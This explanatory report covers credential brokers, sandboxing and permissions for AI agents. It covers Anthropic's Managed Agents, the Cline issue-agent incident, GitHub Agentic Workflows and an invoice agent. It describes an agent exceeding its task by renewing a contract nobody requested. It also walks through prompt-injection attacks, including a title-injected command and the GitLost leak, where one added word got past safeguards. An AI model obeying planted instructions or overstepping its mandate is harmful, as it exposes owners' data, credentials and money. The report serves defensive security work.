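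Agents can now use outside services without handling the credentials. For code repositories, Anthropic uses the customer's token to copy the repository into the sandbox when the sandbox starts. It also configures Git, the standard program for managing code, so that later uploads and downloads work without the agent handling the token. Anthropic's April account says it wires the token into the local Git settings, which, taken literally, would leave the token in a file that the agent's code could read. The developer guidance *Managed Agents* describes a safer arrangement, in which the token never enters the container and a proxy at Anthropic adds it after the request has left.

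Anthropic keeps connector tokens in a vault, an encrypted store outside the sandbox, and a proxy uses them on the agent's behalf. The vault and proxy together form a credential broker.

### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose the insurance company from the earlier example builds its support agent on this service. The company stores the support worker's token for the case-management system in a vault, filed under the address of the connector that needs it. According to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, the API accepts the token but never returns it. When the worker asks for a summary of a complaint, the company's application starts a session and tells Anthropic which vault to use.

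As before, Claude requests the "read case" tool. The harness records the request in the session log and, if the company has kept the default setting for connectors, waits for someone to approve it. It then passes the request to the proxy with a token that identifies the session. The proxy uses that token to fetch the case-management credential from the vault and calls the connector. The proxy then returns the case record to the harness, which logs it and adds it to Claude's context.

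| Component | What it handles during the call | Access to the case-management credential |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | The conversation, the request and the returned record | None |
| Harness | The same text and the session's identity | None |
| Session log | Every message, tool call and result | None |
| Vault | The stored credentials | Stores it in encrypted form |
| Proxy | The session token, the request and the record | Uses it for the call |
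| Connector | The command and the case record | Receives it with the request |
| Sandbox | Nothing | None |

The sandbox may not exist yet. If Claude next writes a script to sort the customer's letters by date, the harness starts a container and runs the script there, with access to the letters but not the token. The case record is less well protected than the credential, because it is now in Claude's context and in the session log.

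The redesign also made the service faster. Previously, every session had to wait for a container to start and copy the repository, even if Claude only needed to answer a question. Now Claude can begin as soon as the harness has read the log. The median wait for the first token, the first fragment of Claude's response, fell by about 60%. The 95th percentile, which only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed, fell by more than 90%. Anthropic doesn't give the times in seconds. A session that runs code still needs a container, but according to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), the container now starts while Claude is already reasoning.

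### Programs that expect a key

Many command-line programs read a key from an environment variable and send it to a service without using a connector. In June, Anthropic extended the vault to cover these programs. The variable in the sandbox now contains a meaningless placeholder. When a program sends the placeholder to an approved address, a proxy outside the sandbox replaces it with the real key. If the program sends it anywhere else, the recipient gets only the placeholder.

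This doesn't work for every program. Some check the format of a key when they start and reject the placeholder. Others, including Amazon's cloud tools, use the secret to calculate a signature for each request, and a signature calculated from a placeholder is invalid. A program may also exchange its stored key for a temporary token. The proxy replaces placeholders only in outgoing requests, so the new token arrives in the sandbox unprotected. Anthropic advises customers to make the exchange themselves and store the resulting token in the vault.

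The proxy can insert the key into a request's headers or its body. Most services expect the key in a header, which carries technical information about the request. The body carries the content, such as the text of a new document, which the agent often writes. If the proxy replaces placeholders in the body, the agent could write the placeholder into a document on the approved service and then read the document back with the real key in it. Customers can restrict replacement to headers, but Anthropic allows both by default.

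Pluto Security, an outside firm, tested the service soon after launch. Its report, *Securing Claude Managed Agents*, says the researchers found no way to reach vault credentials or get around the network controls from inside the sandbox. But they could read any secret that a customer had put in an ordinary environment variable, a shared file or the agent's instructions. They also criticized the April defaults, under which an agent built from the quick-start guide had all eight built-in tools, ran them without asking for confirmation and could connect to any internet address.

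The application's own API key also needs protection. Pluto Security found that one key gave access to every agent, session and event log in a workspace (the area where a customer groups its projects). A vault helps little if an agent can read this key.

### Running the sandbox in the customer's network

Some customers don't want the agent's working files to leave their own network. Once the harness had moved out of the container, Anthropic could let them run the sandbox themselves. In May 2026, it announced self-hosted sandboxes and MCP tunnels in *New in Claude Managed Agents*.

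To use a self-hosted sandbox, the customer runs a program called a worker, which connects out to Anthropic and checks for jobs. When a session starts, the worker claims it and downloads the agent's skills (instructions and scripts for particular kinds of work) and any stored memory. Claude and the harness still run at Anthropic. When Claude issues a command or file read, the worker carries it out locally and sends back the result.

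An MCP tunnel lets Anthropic reach a connector inside the customer's network, such as one for an internal database, without the customer opening its firewall to incoming traffic. The customer runs two programs. The first opens and maintains an outbound connection through the network company Cloudflare. When Claude calls the connector, the request travels back along that connection to the second program, a proxy, which decrypts it and forwards it to the right connector. OpenAI offers a similar service, *Secure MCP Tunnel*.

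Anthropic's *MCP tunnels* says that Cloudflare cannot read the requests or responses, because only the customer holds the key that decrypts traffic at the customer's end. Cloudflare can see when the connection is in use, how much data passes and which address the customer connects from. The tunnel does not log in to the connector, so the connector must still check each request's credential. The customer also has two new secrets to protect. According to Anthropic, an attacker who obtained both the tunnel's token and one of its private keys could impersonate the proxy and read requests, including the access tokens inside them. In early December, MCP tunnels were still a research preview with no promise of continued support.

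On 12 November, Anthropic opened a private beta that lets customers run almost all of the service themselves (*Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter*). The harness, sandboxes, credentials and session history can all stay with the customer, according to Pogorelec's *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (2026). The model stays with Anthropic, although KIberblick's *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz* (2026) reports that customers may choose another provider.

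| | Standard service | Self-hosted sandbox | Self-hosted service (private beta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic or another provider |
| Harness and session log | Anthropic | Anthropic | Customer |
| Agent's code and working files | Anthropic | Customer | Customer |
| Network rules for that code | Customer sets them, Anthropic enforces them | Customer | Customer |
| What the provider still receives | All session data | Conversation, tool inputs and outputs, skills and stored memory | The context of each model request |

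The data in the last row is easy to overlook. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* says that tool inputs and outputs go to Anthropic, because the model needs them to decide what to do next. If Claude opens a contract with its file-reading tool, the text of the contract goes to Anthropic. Two descriptions of the product therefore overstate how much stays with the customer. In its May announcement, Anthropic says that files and repositories don't leave the customer's perimeter. Red Hat, a software company that tested a self-hosted sandbox with its own tools, says that the customer's data "stays home" and that only sanitised results go back to Anthropic. A customer that wants to send only sanitised results has to build the step that sanitises them. The same applies to a tunnel, since the connector's response also goes to Anthropic.

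Anthropic keeps the transcripts of its hosted sessions until the customer deletes them, so neither the standard service nor self-hosted sandboxes qualify for zero data retention, an agreement not to keep data after processing it. Le Monde Informatique's *Anthropic ouvre l'auto-hébergement de Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that the fully self-hosted version can qualify under certain conditions. Even then, the model provider has to process whatever text the agent sends it.

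Customers who run the sandbox also have to secure it. Anthropic's *Security model* makes them responsible for the software in the sandbox, the network rules, the isolation between sessions and the safety of the worker's key. Anthropic can't inspect the sandbox for tampering. It may notice unusual use of the worker's key, but it can't know that the key has been stolen. Anyone with the key can claim jobs from the whole queue and submit results, so Anthropic recommends a separate queue for each group of users who shouldn't see one another's work.

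Self-hosting the sandbox also removes some of the built-in credential protection. A self-hosted sandbox can't use Anthropic's automatic repository set-up, and the customer has to run its own proxy to replace placeholders with real keys. A company might move the sandbox into its own network for security, find that its command-line tools no longer work, and fix them by putting real keys in environment variables, which would recreate the main weakness of Anthropic's original design. Some commercial sandbox providers, including Vercel and Cloudflare, can add the keys outside the sandbox instead.

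### Other places to keep the secret

Environment variables are still common because nearly every program supports them. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of attacks on agents by the company's security testers, who repeatedly found readable secrets in environment variables, settings files and command histories. Where egress controls stopped the testers from sending secrets directly to an outside server, the testers persuaded the agents, over several messages, to reveal them in the chat. Blocking the network therefore doesn't remove the need to keep secrets out of the agent's environment.

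Several companies use an injecting proxy, the method behind Anthropic's placeholders. Google uses one in its own managed agents, as Schmid explains in *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (2026). Some of the differences between these companies' implementations affect security.

Vercel's proxy overwrites any header of the same name that the agent's code sets. This stops an attacker from substituting their own key for the customer's, the method used in the Cowork leak through an approved domain. Anthropic's vault replaces only the placeholder, so it would presumably let an attacker's key through.

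Docker, whose software runs containers, puts its proxy on the user's computer. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the proxy also checks some responses. For instance, if a service repeats a custom secret in an error message, the proxy masks the secret before the message reaches the sandbox. Docker warns that the proxy can miss a secret that the service has split up or altered.

OpenAI leaves more of the work to the customer. For its Agents API, OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends a broker that the customer sets up outside the sandbox. One key stays inside, where the agent's code can read it. OpenAI accepts that an attacker may steal this key, but it would be nearly useless to them because it can only connect an environment to OpenAI's service. Such a narrow key works well here because the program that holds it has only one job.

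Agyn, an open-source platform for running agents, puts each connector in its own container and gives a secret only to the container that needs it (Benkovich and Valkov, *Agyn*, 2026). The containers have separate files and processes, and communicate over a network connection internal to the group. An attacker who takes over the email connector gets the email credential but not the database password, which is in another container. A single proxy that holds every credential would expose them all if it were compromised.

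But in Agyn the connector holds a real secret, so a badly written connector could include it in an error message to the agent. The Agyn paper, written by employees of the company that develops it, claims that even a compromised model cannot leak credentials. This claim is untested because the paper's evaluation is a table comparing the features of five platforms, with no attempted attacks.

| Placement | Can the agent's code read the secret? | Main weakness |
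|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | Yes | One command reveals it |
| Injecting proxy | No, unless a service sends it back | Some programs need the real key; the proxy is a valuable target |
| Separate container for each connector | No, unless the connector reveals it | Each connector must protect its own secret |

GitHub avoids the problem in one of its agents by giving the agent no secrets. This is the safest choice when another program can check the agent's output and act on it.

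### Theft and misuse

Ubl and Arora, whose company sells an injecting proxy, acknowledge that it prevents the agent's code from copying a credential but not from misusing it while the agent runs. If an attacker plants an instruction telling the insurance agent to close every open case, the proxy will add a valid credential to each request, and the case-management system will carry out the requests without the attacker ever needing to see the credential.

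How much a broker helps depends on how quickly an attacker can do damage. A thief can use a stolen token from anywhere, outside the agent's logs and restrictions, until it expires or someone revokes it. For a two-hour session, keeping a 90-day token out of the sandbox cuts the attacker's time by a factor of 1,080. That helps a great deal if the attacker wants to read new customer records as they arrive, but makes almost no difference if a single request can delete the database.

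Managed Agents can also run on a schedule, which weakens the two-hour limit. An agent that reads the same poisoned document every night could repeat the same harmful action each time. Misuse doesn't always require a planted instruction. NVIDIA's testers found agents that held one employee's credentials but took requests from anyone on the internal network. A broker would have served those requests too, so the company has to restrict who can use the agent and give it no more access than the person making the request has.

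Supporters of brokers reply that the broker is a convenient place to limit how keys are used. The simplest limit is on where a key can go, and Anthropic lets customers list the addresses to which the proxy may send each one. Anthropic warns that if the customer chooses "unrestricted" instead, only the sandbox's general network rules limit where the key can go. A list of addresses prevents the agent from sending the case-management key to a stranger's server, but not from closing cases, because those requests go to an allowed address.

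A stricter proxy can inspect the method and path of each request, which usually indicate whether it reads, changes or deletes something. The company could then allow requests that read cases and block those that delete them. Red Hat's test used OpenShell, an open-source sandbox that can also check which program is making the request. It could, for example, let the agent's main program contact GitHub but block a general-purpose download tool. This check is less useful if the approved program can run any script the agent writes. Some services accept every kind of request at one path, with the actual command in the body, so the proxy has to interpret that service's commands to tell a harmless request from a dangerous one.

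The most precise limit is on the action itself. Ubl and Arora recommend tools that can do only what the task requires. A typical "read case" tool accepts any case number, so a planted instruction can make Claude request a different case. They would instead give the agent a tool that the company's application has already tied to one customer, so Claude can request that customer's record but cannot specify another customer. Short-lived tokens for a single task can apply the same limit in the case-management system, so the limit holds even if the tool has a flaw.

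These narrow tools take more work to build and remove some of the flexibility that makes agents useful. With a command line and a general credential, an agent can handle requests that nobody planned for. But if the agent only has to read a customer's file, the company knows in advance what access it needs and has little reason to accept the wider risk. When an agent investigates an unfamiliar fault in a live system, the company may not know what access it needs until the agent is halfway through. In that case, the company can start the agent with read access only and require a separate decision before the broker allows any change.

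## Cline and GitHub: agents in the software build pipeline

An agent that holds no valuable credentials can still put credentials at risk if it can change files that a program with more access later runs. Software companies face this risk in their build pipelines, where agents now work alongside the jobs that publish new versions to users.

### What a build pipeline does

A build pipeline is a series of automated jobs that turn source code into a finished program and deliver it. One job downloads the other software the program needs, another runs tests, and a release job packages the result and uploads it to a registry, the public store from which users' computers download it. Many projects run these jobs on GitHub Actions, a service of the code-hosting site GitHub. A project sets up workflows, each made of one or more jobs, and chooses what starts them, such as a change to the code, a scheduled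 time, or a new issue (a bug report or request that anyone can post on a public project). GitHub then runs each job on a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine.

The release job needs a credential to prove to the registry that the upload comes from the project. Anyone else who gets that credential can send their own code to all the project's users, many of whom install updates automatically. GitHub (2026) describes attackers who get into one project, steal credentials and use them to publish malware under trusted names. The malware steals more credentials from the people who install it, and in the past year such attacks have spread to hundreds of open-source projects. In its March security plans for Actions, GitHub (2026) noted that many pipeline attacks rely on confusion about what starts a job, which permissions it has and where it runs.

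### Cline's issue-sorting agent

Cline is an open-source coding agent with about five million installations. On 21 December 2025, its developers added a workflow in which Claude read each new GitHub issue, looked through the code and posted a first response. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), any GitHub user could start the workflow by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands while handling it. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, adds in *Clinejection* (2026) that the workflow copied the issue's title directly into Claude's prompt. Anyone opening an issue could therefore use its title to tell Claude to run commands.

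The job's permissions looked modest. It could read the project's code and write to issues, but it could not change the code or publish anything. The only secret directly exposed to it was the Claude API key.

It did, however, share a cache with Cline's release job, which published a test version every night and held the credentials to do so. A cache keeps files such as downloaded libraries so that the next job doesn't have to fetch them again. On GitHub, workflows that ran on a project's main branch shared one cache, and a job could write to it even if its author had never set up caching. The release job loaded its libraries from this cache, so an attacker who controlled the issue-sorting job could leave altered files there, and the release job would run them with access to the publishing credentials. GitHub doesn't let a job overwrite an existing cache entry, but Khan showed that an attacker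 could get around that rule.

| | Issue-sorting job | Nightly release job |
|---|---|---|
| What started it | Any GitHub user's new issue | A nightly schedule |
| Publishing credentials | None | Tokens for three registries |
| Shared cache | Could write to it | Loaded and ran files from it |
| How a stranger could influence it | Through the text of an issue | Through the cache |

A reviewer could see the danger of the first job only by also checking who uses the files it can write. Someone who reviewed the job by itself might have concluded that the worst it could do was leak an API key and post nonsense.

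A publishing token stolen from Cline's nightly job could publish its ordinary releases as well as its test versions, so the "nightly" label made these tokens seem safer than they were. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX tie a token to the publisher, and npm, the main registry for JavaScript software, ties it to the package. Cline published both kinds of release under the same identities.

### From the first report to the unauthorised release

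Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He tried again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, got no useful reply, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began to replace its credentials. By then the flaw had been open for 50 days, 39 of them after the first report.

The next day, an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they had Cline's npm and OpenVSX credentials and that both still worked. Khan passed the warning on to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had replaced all its publishing credentials and that the old ones were no longer valid.

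This was wrong about npm. Cline had deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active, and removing the agent had not revoked it. Cline had checked npm's management page for the organisation, which listed no active tokens, but that page did not display the exposed one. Trying to use the exposed token would have revealed the mistake.

On 17 February at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Installing it also installed OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. Cline published a clean version just under eight hours later and revoked the correct token. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. Some may have been automated or repeat downloads, so the number of people affected is uncertain. The release did not include Cline's code-editor extensions, which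 most of its users have, and Cline's audit found no unauthorised versions of them.

Likhith works for StepSecurity, a firm whose monitoring flagged the release after 14 minutes. Earlier versions had come through trusted publishing, in which the registry checks the identity of the project's workflow instead of a stored token. Version 2.3.0 came from an ordinary user account and had no record of where it was built.

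Cline and Likhith disagree about how harmful the release was. Cline says it delivered no malicious code, since OpenClaw is a legitimate program and the rest of the package was unchanged. Likhith says OpenClaw is dangerous to install secretly because it keeps running in the background, has wide access to the computer and stays there after the user removes Cline. Likhith has the better argument, since even a legitimate program with that much access is a risk to someone who never agreed to install it. Likhith also cites a serious flaw in older versions of OpenClaw, but this point is weaker because the altered package installed the latest version, which presumably included the fix. However harmful OpenClaw itself was, the attacker could have used the same token to publish a program that stole passwords.

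How the attacker got the token is less certain. The security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), attributes the release to a compromised publishing token. Khan had tested the first step of the attack on a copy of Cline's project, where Claude ran the planted command in every attempt. He also found that nightly release jobs in Cline's real pipeline had failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way typical of a cache-tampering tool he had published. Someone had apparently altered the cache before the disclosure.

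Khan considers the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in, but he says it is unclear whether the attacker used it. Nobody has publicly identified the attacker or shown that the same person tampered with the cache, corresponded anonymously and published version 2.3.0. A hijacked agent likely led to the release, but this is unproven.

### Closing the path between the two jobs

Cline removed its issue-sorting agent and said that any future version would be read-only and have no shell. It stopped using caches in every workflow that handles publishing credentials. Khan had recommended this, arguing that a trustworthy release is worth a few extra minutes of build time. Cline also now tests whether a revoked credential still works, instead of relying on a management page. Khan also recommended publishing test versions under a separate name, with credentials that give no access to the real product,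 but Cline's published list of changes doesn't include this.

Cline now publishes to npm only through trusted publishing and keeps no long-lived npm token. Earlier releases had already used trusted publishing, but Likhith's account suggests that it could not protect users while an old token could still publish the same package.

Even with trusted publishing, an attacker who can run code inside the release job may still be able to publish while the job is running. *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* (trackr.live) describes a different attack, in which the attacker poisoned the project's pipeline before it built the package. The build record correctly identified that pipeline as the source of the package, so it offered no protection.

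Since May, npm has also offered staged publishing, which holds a new version until a person approves it with a second login factor. If Cline had been able to use this in February, the stolen publishing token alone would not have been enough to release version 2.3.0. Projects have to opt in, however, and the approval adds a manual step to every release.

Users can reduce their exposure by waiting before they install new versions. Since July, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing software updates, has by default waited three days before proposing a new version, much longer than the eight hours that version 2.3.0 was available. It still proposes security fixes immediately. npm version 12 also blocks scripts that run during installation unless the user approves them. That would probably have stopped the OpenClaw installation, though an attacker could have altered Cline's program instead.

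In June, GitHub began limiting jobs to read-only access to the main branch's cache if anyone other than the project's collaborators can start them, according to its *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026). Cline's issue-sorting job appears to fit that description. Legitimate workflows of the same kind can no longer save files there for later runs, so their owners need a separate, trusted workflow to fill the cache.

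The new rule depends on the event that starts a job, regardless of what the job reads. A scheduled job can still write to the cache, so if a project switched its agent from sorting issues as they arrive to sorting them every night, the agent would regain write access while still reading text from strangers. According to the trackr.live article, risk also remains wherever an attacker's input reaches a trusted job that writes to the cache, and on GitHub Enterprise Server, which companies run themselves and which lacks the restriction. GitHub has since added a setting to limit cache access for individual workflows or jobs, which the owner of a nightly agent can use to remove its write access.

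### An architecture that expects a hostile agent

In February 2026, the month of the Cline release, GitHub previewed GitHub Agentic Workflows, its own system for running agents in Actions. The user describes a task in plain language, such as sorting new issues or updating documentation. A compiler turns the description into an Actions workflow, and an agent such as Copilot, Claude or Codex carries out the task. The system became generally available on 28 October, on free and paid plans (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*).

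GitHub's *Under the hood*, which describes the architecture as of March, assumes that the agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't and will misuse the channels it is allowed to use. An ordinary Actions job is a poor place for such an agent because all the programs in it share one runner and can read the tokens stored there.

GitHub divides its protection into three layers. The substrate, the lowest layer, consists of the runner's virtual machine, the containers on it and the kernel that keeps them apart. The configuration layer determines which components exist, how they connect and which container receives each token. The planning layer splits the work into stages and specifies what each stage may do and what it may pass to the next. GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the system's documentation, openly describes the limits of each layer.

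| Layer | What it controls | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Substrate | Separation of memory, processes and network connections | A flaw in the kernel, container software, firewall or connector gateway |
| Configuration | Components, connections and the placing of tokens | An author who grants too much access |
| Planning | The order of stages and what passes between them | Rules that permit a harmful result |

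The compiler, part of the configuration layer, checks a workflow before it can run. In strict mode, the default, it rejects any workflow that gives the agent write permission or uses a wildcard to approve whole families of web addresses. It also pins each third-party component to an exact version, so nobody can swap in a different one later.

#### The agent's container and the tokens outside it

Within a single build job, the agent runs in its own container, and its web traffic must go through a firewall that forwards requests only to approved domains. As with the credential broker, the tokens are kept outside the agent's container. A separate proxy container holds the token for the model. A third container, the MCP gateway, holds the connectors' tokens and starts each connector in its own container.

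GitHub cautions that the model proxy does not check who is calling it from inside the agent's container. Malicious code there could send its own requests to the model at the customer's expense. The gateway needs special protection because it can start new containers on the runner. An attacker who controlled the gateway could probably take over the whole machine.

Coding agents also need compilers, libraries and other programs that are already on the runner. Copying all of them into the container would have repeated the set-up work and forced GitHub to approve more download sites. GitHub instead gives the agent a read-only view of the runner's files and hides selected locations behind empty folders. This protects secrets only if every location that might contain one is hidden. The home folder is an obvious concern because many command-line tools store credentials there, and the documentation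 describes a mode in which the agent can read and write it.

#### Staged and checked writes

An agent without secrets could still flood a project with pointless issues or post offensive links. GitHub therefore doesn't let the agent change anything directly. The agent reads the project through a read-only connector. To post a comment or propose a code change, it submits a request, which the system stores until the agent has finished.

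Fixed rules then check the stored requests. They first discard requests for any type of action that the workflow's author has not allowed. They also limit the number of actions, for example to three pull requests (proposed code changes) per run, and remove unwanted links and anything that looks like a password or token from the content.

A separate job then has an AI model check the remaining output for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy violations. This job cannot write to the project and returns only a pass or a fail. A fail ends the workflow before anything is posted. After a pass, another job carries out each action with only the permission it needs. For instance, the job that posts a comment can write to issues but not to code.

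The fixed rules and the AI check fail in different ways. An attacker's instructions can't change a limit of three pull requests, but the limit doesn't ensure that those three are any good. The AI check can assess a code change it has never seen before, but a planted instruction might influence it as well as the agent. By default it uses the same kind of model as the agent, and it reads the agent's output, which an attacker may have shaped. Unlike the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, it can't be shielded from the agent's own words, because it has to inspect what the agent wrote. Projects can add conventional security scanners alongside it.

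#### Logs at each boundary

Each component between the agent and the outside world keeps its own log. The firewall records network destinations, the model proxy records details of requests and responses, and the gateway and connectors record tool calls. GitHub also logs sensitive actions inside the agent's container, such as reading environment variables.

After an attack, the outside logs are more reliable because a hijacked agent cannot directly edit them. They also cover the routes by which data could leave. In the cache attack that trackr.live describes, however, GitHub's audit log did not record the poisoned write, so investigators could not use it to identify the job responsible.

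### One hostile issue in both designs

Suppose a stranger opens an issue that tells the agent to install a "helper" program before it sorts anything, and the program is malicious.

| Step | Cline's workflow | GitHub Agentic Workflows |
|---|---|---|
| The issue arrives | Any GitHub user can start the agent | The system checks roles and permissions, then cleans the text |
| The agent obeys | The program runs on the runner, next to an API key | The program runs in a container without tokens |
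| The program looks for a way out | It can write to the shared cache | It can reach approved domains and submit requests |
| The agent finishes | The release job later loads the altered files | Rules and an AI model check the requests |
| Likely worst result | A malicious release to Cline's users | A harmful comment or proposed code change |

GitHub's design doesn't rely on any of the early steps working. The cleaning step shortens very long texts, removes hidden control characters, disables HTML tags and deletes links to unapproved sites. This blocks several technical tricks, but a request in plain English passes through unchanged. The firewall may not stop the download either, because a workflow for JavaScript projects often has npm on its list of approved domains, and anyone can publish a package there.

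The stranger's program may therefore run in both cases. In Cline's workflow, it could then affect a job that held publishing credentials. In GitHub's, the intended way to affect anything outside the container is to submit a request of a kind the author allowed. *Under the hood* doesn't discuss the shared cache, but the container's restrictions should keep the program away from it. Since June, the cache has also been read-only for workflows that a stranger's issue starts.

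When the preview began, a person always had to approve an agent's pull request before it was merged, according to ITdaily's *GitHub launches Agentic Workflows for automated repository management*. This review can keep an agent's harmful changes out of a release, provided that the reviewer reads the code. Reviewers who receive many harmless proposals from an agent may become less careful, as Claude Code's users did with permission prompts.

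### GitLost

On 7 July 2026, the security firm Noma disclosed an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows that it named GitLost (SiliconANGLE, *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories*, 2026). The attack required no malware or stolen credentials. When someone assigned an issue, the workflow in Noma's test read the issue's text and posted a comment in reply. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) explains that the workflow's owner had also given it read access to the organisation's other repositories, both public and private.

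In a public repository, Noma's researchers opened an issue that looked like a request from a vice president of sales after a customer meeting. The issue included ordinary points and a question about the contents of a README, a project's introductory file, in a private repository. The organisation's automation assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent fetched the file and posted its text in a public comment. GitHub's safeguards had stopped some versions of the request, but SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* reports that adding the word "additionally" got the request past them.

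The architecture's strongest defences had little to detect or block. The agent was allowed to read the private file, so it did not need to steal a token. Comments were a permitted type of output, and one comment was within any reasonable limit. A filter for passwords or suspicious links would find nothing to remove in ordinary README text. Even an AI checker could not identify a paragraph as private without information about its source. Checking who started the workflow might not have helped either, because the trigger was the assignment by the organisation's own automation, not the stranger's post.

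Accounts differ on whether this was GitHub's flaw or the customer's. SecurityWeek calls it a critical vulnerability, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes it to a misconfigured workflow. The second account is closer to the mechanism, since the leak depended on broad read access that someone had granted. But GitHub markets the system as able to contain a hijacked agent, and an owner could easily think that a "read-only" agent was safe. Sasi Levi, who led Noma's research, attributes the problem to combining access to private data, input from strangers and the ability to post publicly (*GitLost flaw lets attackers trick GitHub AI agent into leaking private repos*). If a workflow can read only the public repository, it has no private data to post.

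The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reported in July that no code fix existed. Noma had suggested a warning in the documentation about sharing access keys between repositories, but GitHub had not added it. GitHub was already working on the underlying problem. In March it had promised rules based on whether a repository is public or private and on the role of whoever wrote the text. When GitHub (2026) opened the system to a wider preview in June, its list of safeguards included an "integrity filter" on the content agents can access. It is unclear whether Noma's workflow had that filter switched on. Filtering by author could have kept the stranger's issue away from the agent, but an agent that sorts issues from the public has to read what strangers write.

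Customers can also configure workflows in ways that bypass the protections. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the protections don't cover workflows with direct write permissions or custom jobs added by customers. A team that finds the staged writes too restrictive might add a job that takes the agent's output and acts on it with a powerful token. The team would keep the agent container, the firewall and the logs, but lose the checks between the agent and the change. According to GitHub's documentation, the design also doesn't address covert channels, in which code leaks data through, for example, the timing of its requests.

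### What the stricter design costs

Each run calls a model to do the task and, if threat detection is on, calls one again for the check. Early in the preview, a run with Copilot's default settings typically cost two "premium requests", GitHub's billing unit for Copilot, though those terms may have changed. GitHub acknowledges in a note published with its *Fix with Copilot for failing Actions now in Pro, Pro+, and Max* that workflows that run on every pull request can build up large bills. The general release in October added spending controls, which also limit how much a stranger can cost a project by opening hundreds of issues. The other safeguards do little to prevent this.

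Owners have to maintain the list of approved domains. If they leave out a site that the agent needs, downloads from it fail. The cleaning step also replaces links to that site in issues with the word "redacted", so a bug report may lose the link that explains the bug. These problems tempt owners to approve more sites than the agent needs.

Delaying writes until the agent has stopped also limits what it can do in one run. It cannot open a pull request, see the project's tests fail and then correct the code. This hardly matters for sorting issues, where a label can appear a few minutes late. A team that wants an agent to repair a failing build over several attempts has to start a new run each time or let the agent test its changes inside the container, where the tests may lack the services they need.

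## An invoice agent: whose identity and authority it uses

GitHub's checks limit the kinds of action an agent can take, but an agent can still take a permitted kind of action for a purpose nobody approved. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that pays a company's approved invoices. The agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to pay for a renewal so it can keep processing invoices. The company already does business with the vendor, and the price is within the agent's payment limit. But a renewal commits the company to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do.

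An employee doing the same job would probably recognise the renewal as a new commitment and ask a manager. Conventional payment software would stop because the renewal matches none of its rules. The agent may infer that the renewal helps with its task, and it has enough access to go ahead.

### Why the payment goes through

A simple payment system might check that the credential is valid, the vendor is approved and the amount is below the limit. The renewal passes all three checks, but none of them tests whether the payment is part of the task the agent was given. A lower limit wouldn't help much, since a subscription may cost less than an ordinary invoice.

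Limits on amounts do solve a related problem. Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026), from a company that sells login and permission software, describes a support agent that should issue only small goodwill refunds. The billing system has a single permission for all changes, `billing:write`, so when someone asks for a full refund on a $10,000 order, the agent can issue it. Auth0 proposes a central rule that compares each refund with the agent's own limit. If the limit is $50, the system blocks a $75 refund.

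Blocking an unapproved renewal requires a rule about what a payment is for. The simplest is probably to have the payment tool accept only the number of an invoice that a person has already approved, and take the payee and amount from that record. An unapproved renewal would have no such number, so the tool would not pay for it. The agent could still renew if it had another way to do so, such as a button on the vendor's website, where the company's card is on file.

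### Borrowed, own and delegated identity

Any such rule also depends on whose identity the agent uses in the payment system. The quickest arrangement is for the agent to use the login of the accounts clerk who runs it, because nobody has to create an account or choose permissions. Clinton considers accountability clear when an employee uses an agent at their own keyboard, because that person answers for the result as for anything else done with their credentials.

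Letting the agent act as the clerk is harder to defend when the clerk isn't watching. If the agent renews the subscription, the payment log shows that the clerk did it, and neither the clerk nor the company can easily prove otherwise. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, compares the practice to sharing passwords and warns that it is especially harmful in financial transactions, where a company must be able to prove who did what. The agent also gets permissions that the clerk uses only occasionally and with judgment. If a finance manager runs the agent, those permissions may include signing contracts. Official guidance reported by Enterprise Security Tech warns that a compromised agent with too much access could approve payments or modify contracts while looking legitimate in the audit log.

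Alternatively, the agent can have a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. Clinton favours this for agents that do one job, such as sorting support tickets. The invoice agent's account could allow it only to read invoices and pay approved ones. The agent's actions would appear in the log under its own name, and the company could disable the account without locking out the clerk.

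But the log would no longer show who had asked for a payment. If ten clerks from different departments share the agent, its account needs enough access for all ten, so a clerk could use it to pay invoices that she could not pay herself. Security engineers call a program that people can misuse this way a confused deputy. Agents can create the same problem for one another. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that some agents pass tasks to other agents that run under their own credentials. An invoice agent that cannot renew a subscription could have it renewed by asking a procurement agent that can, without either agent exceeding its own permissions.

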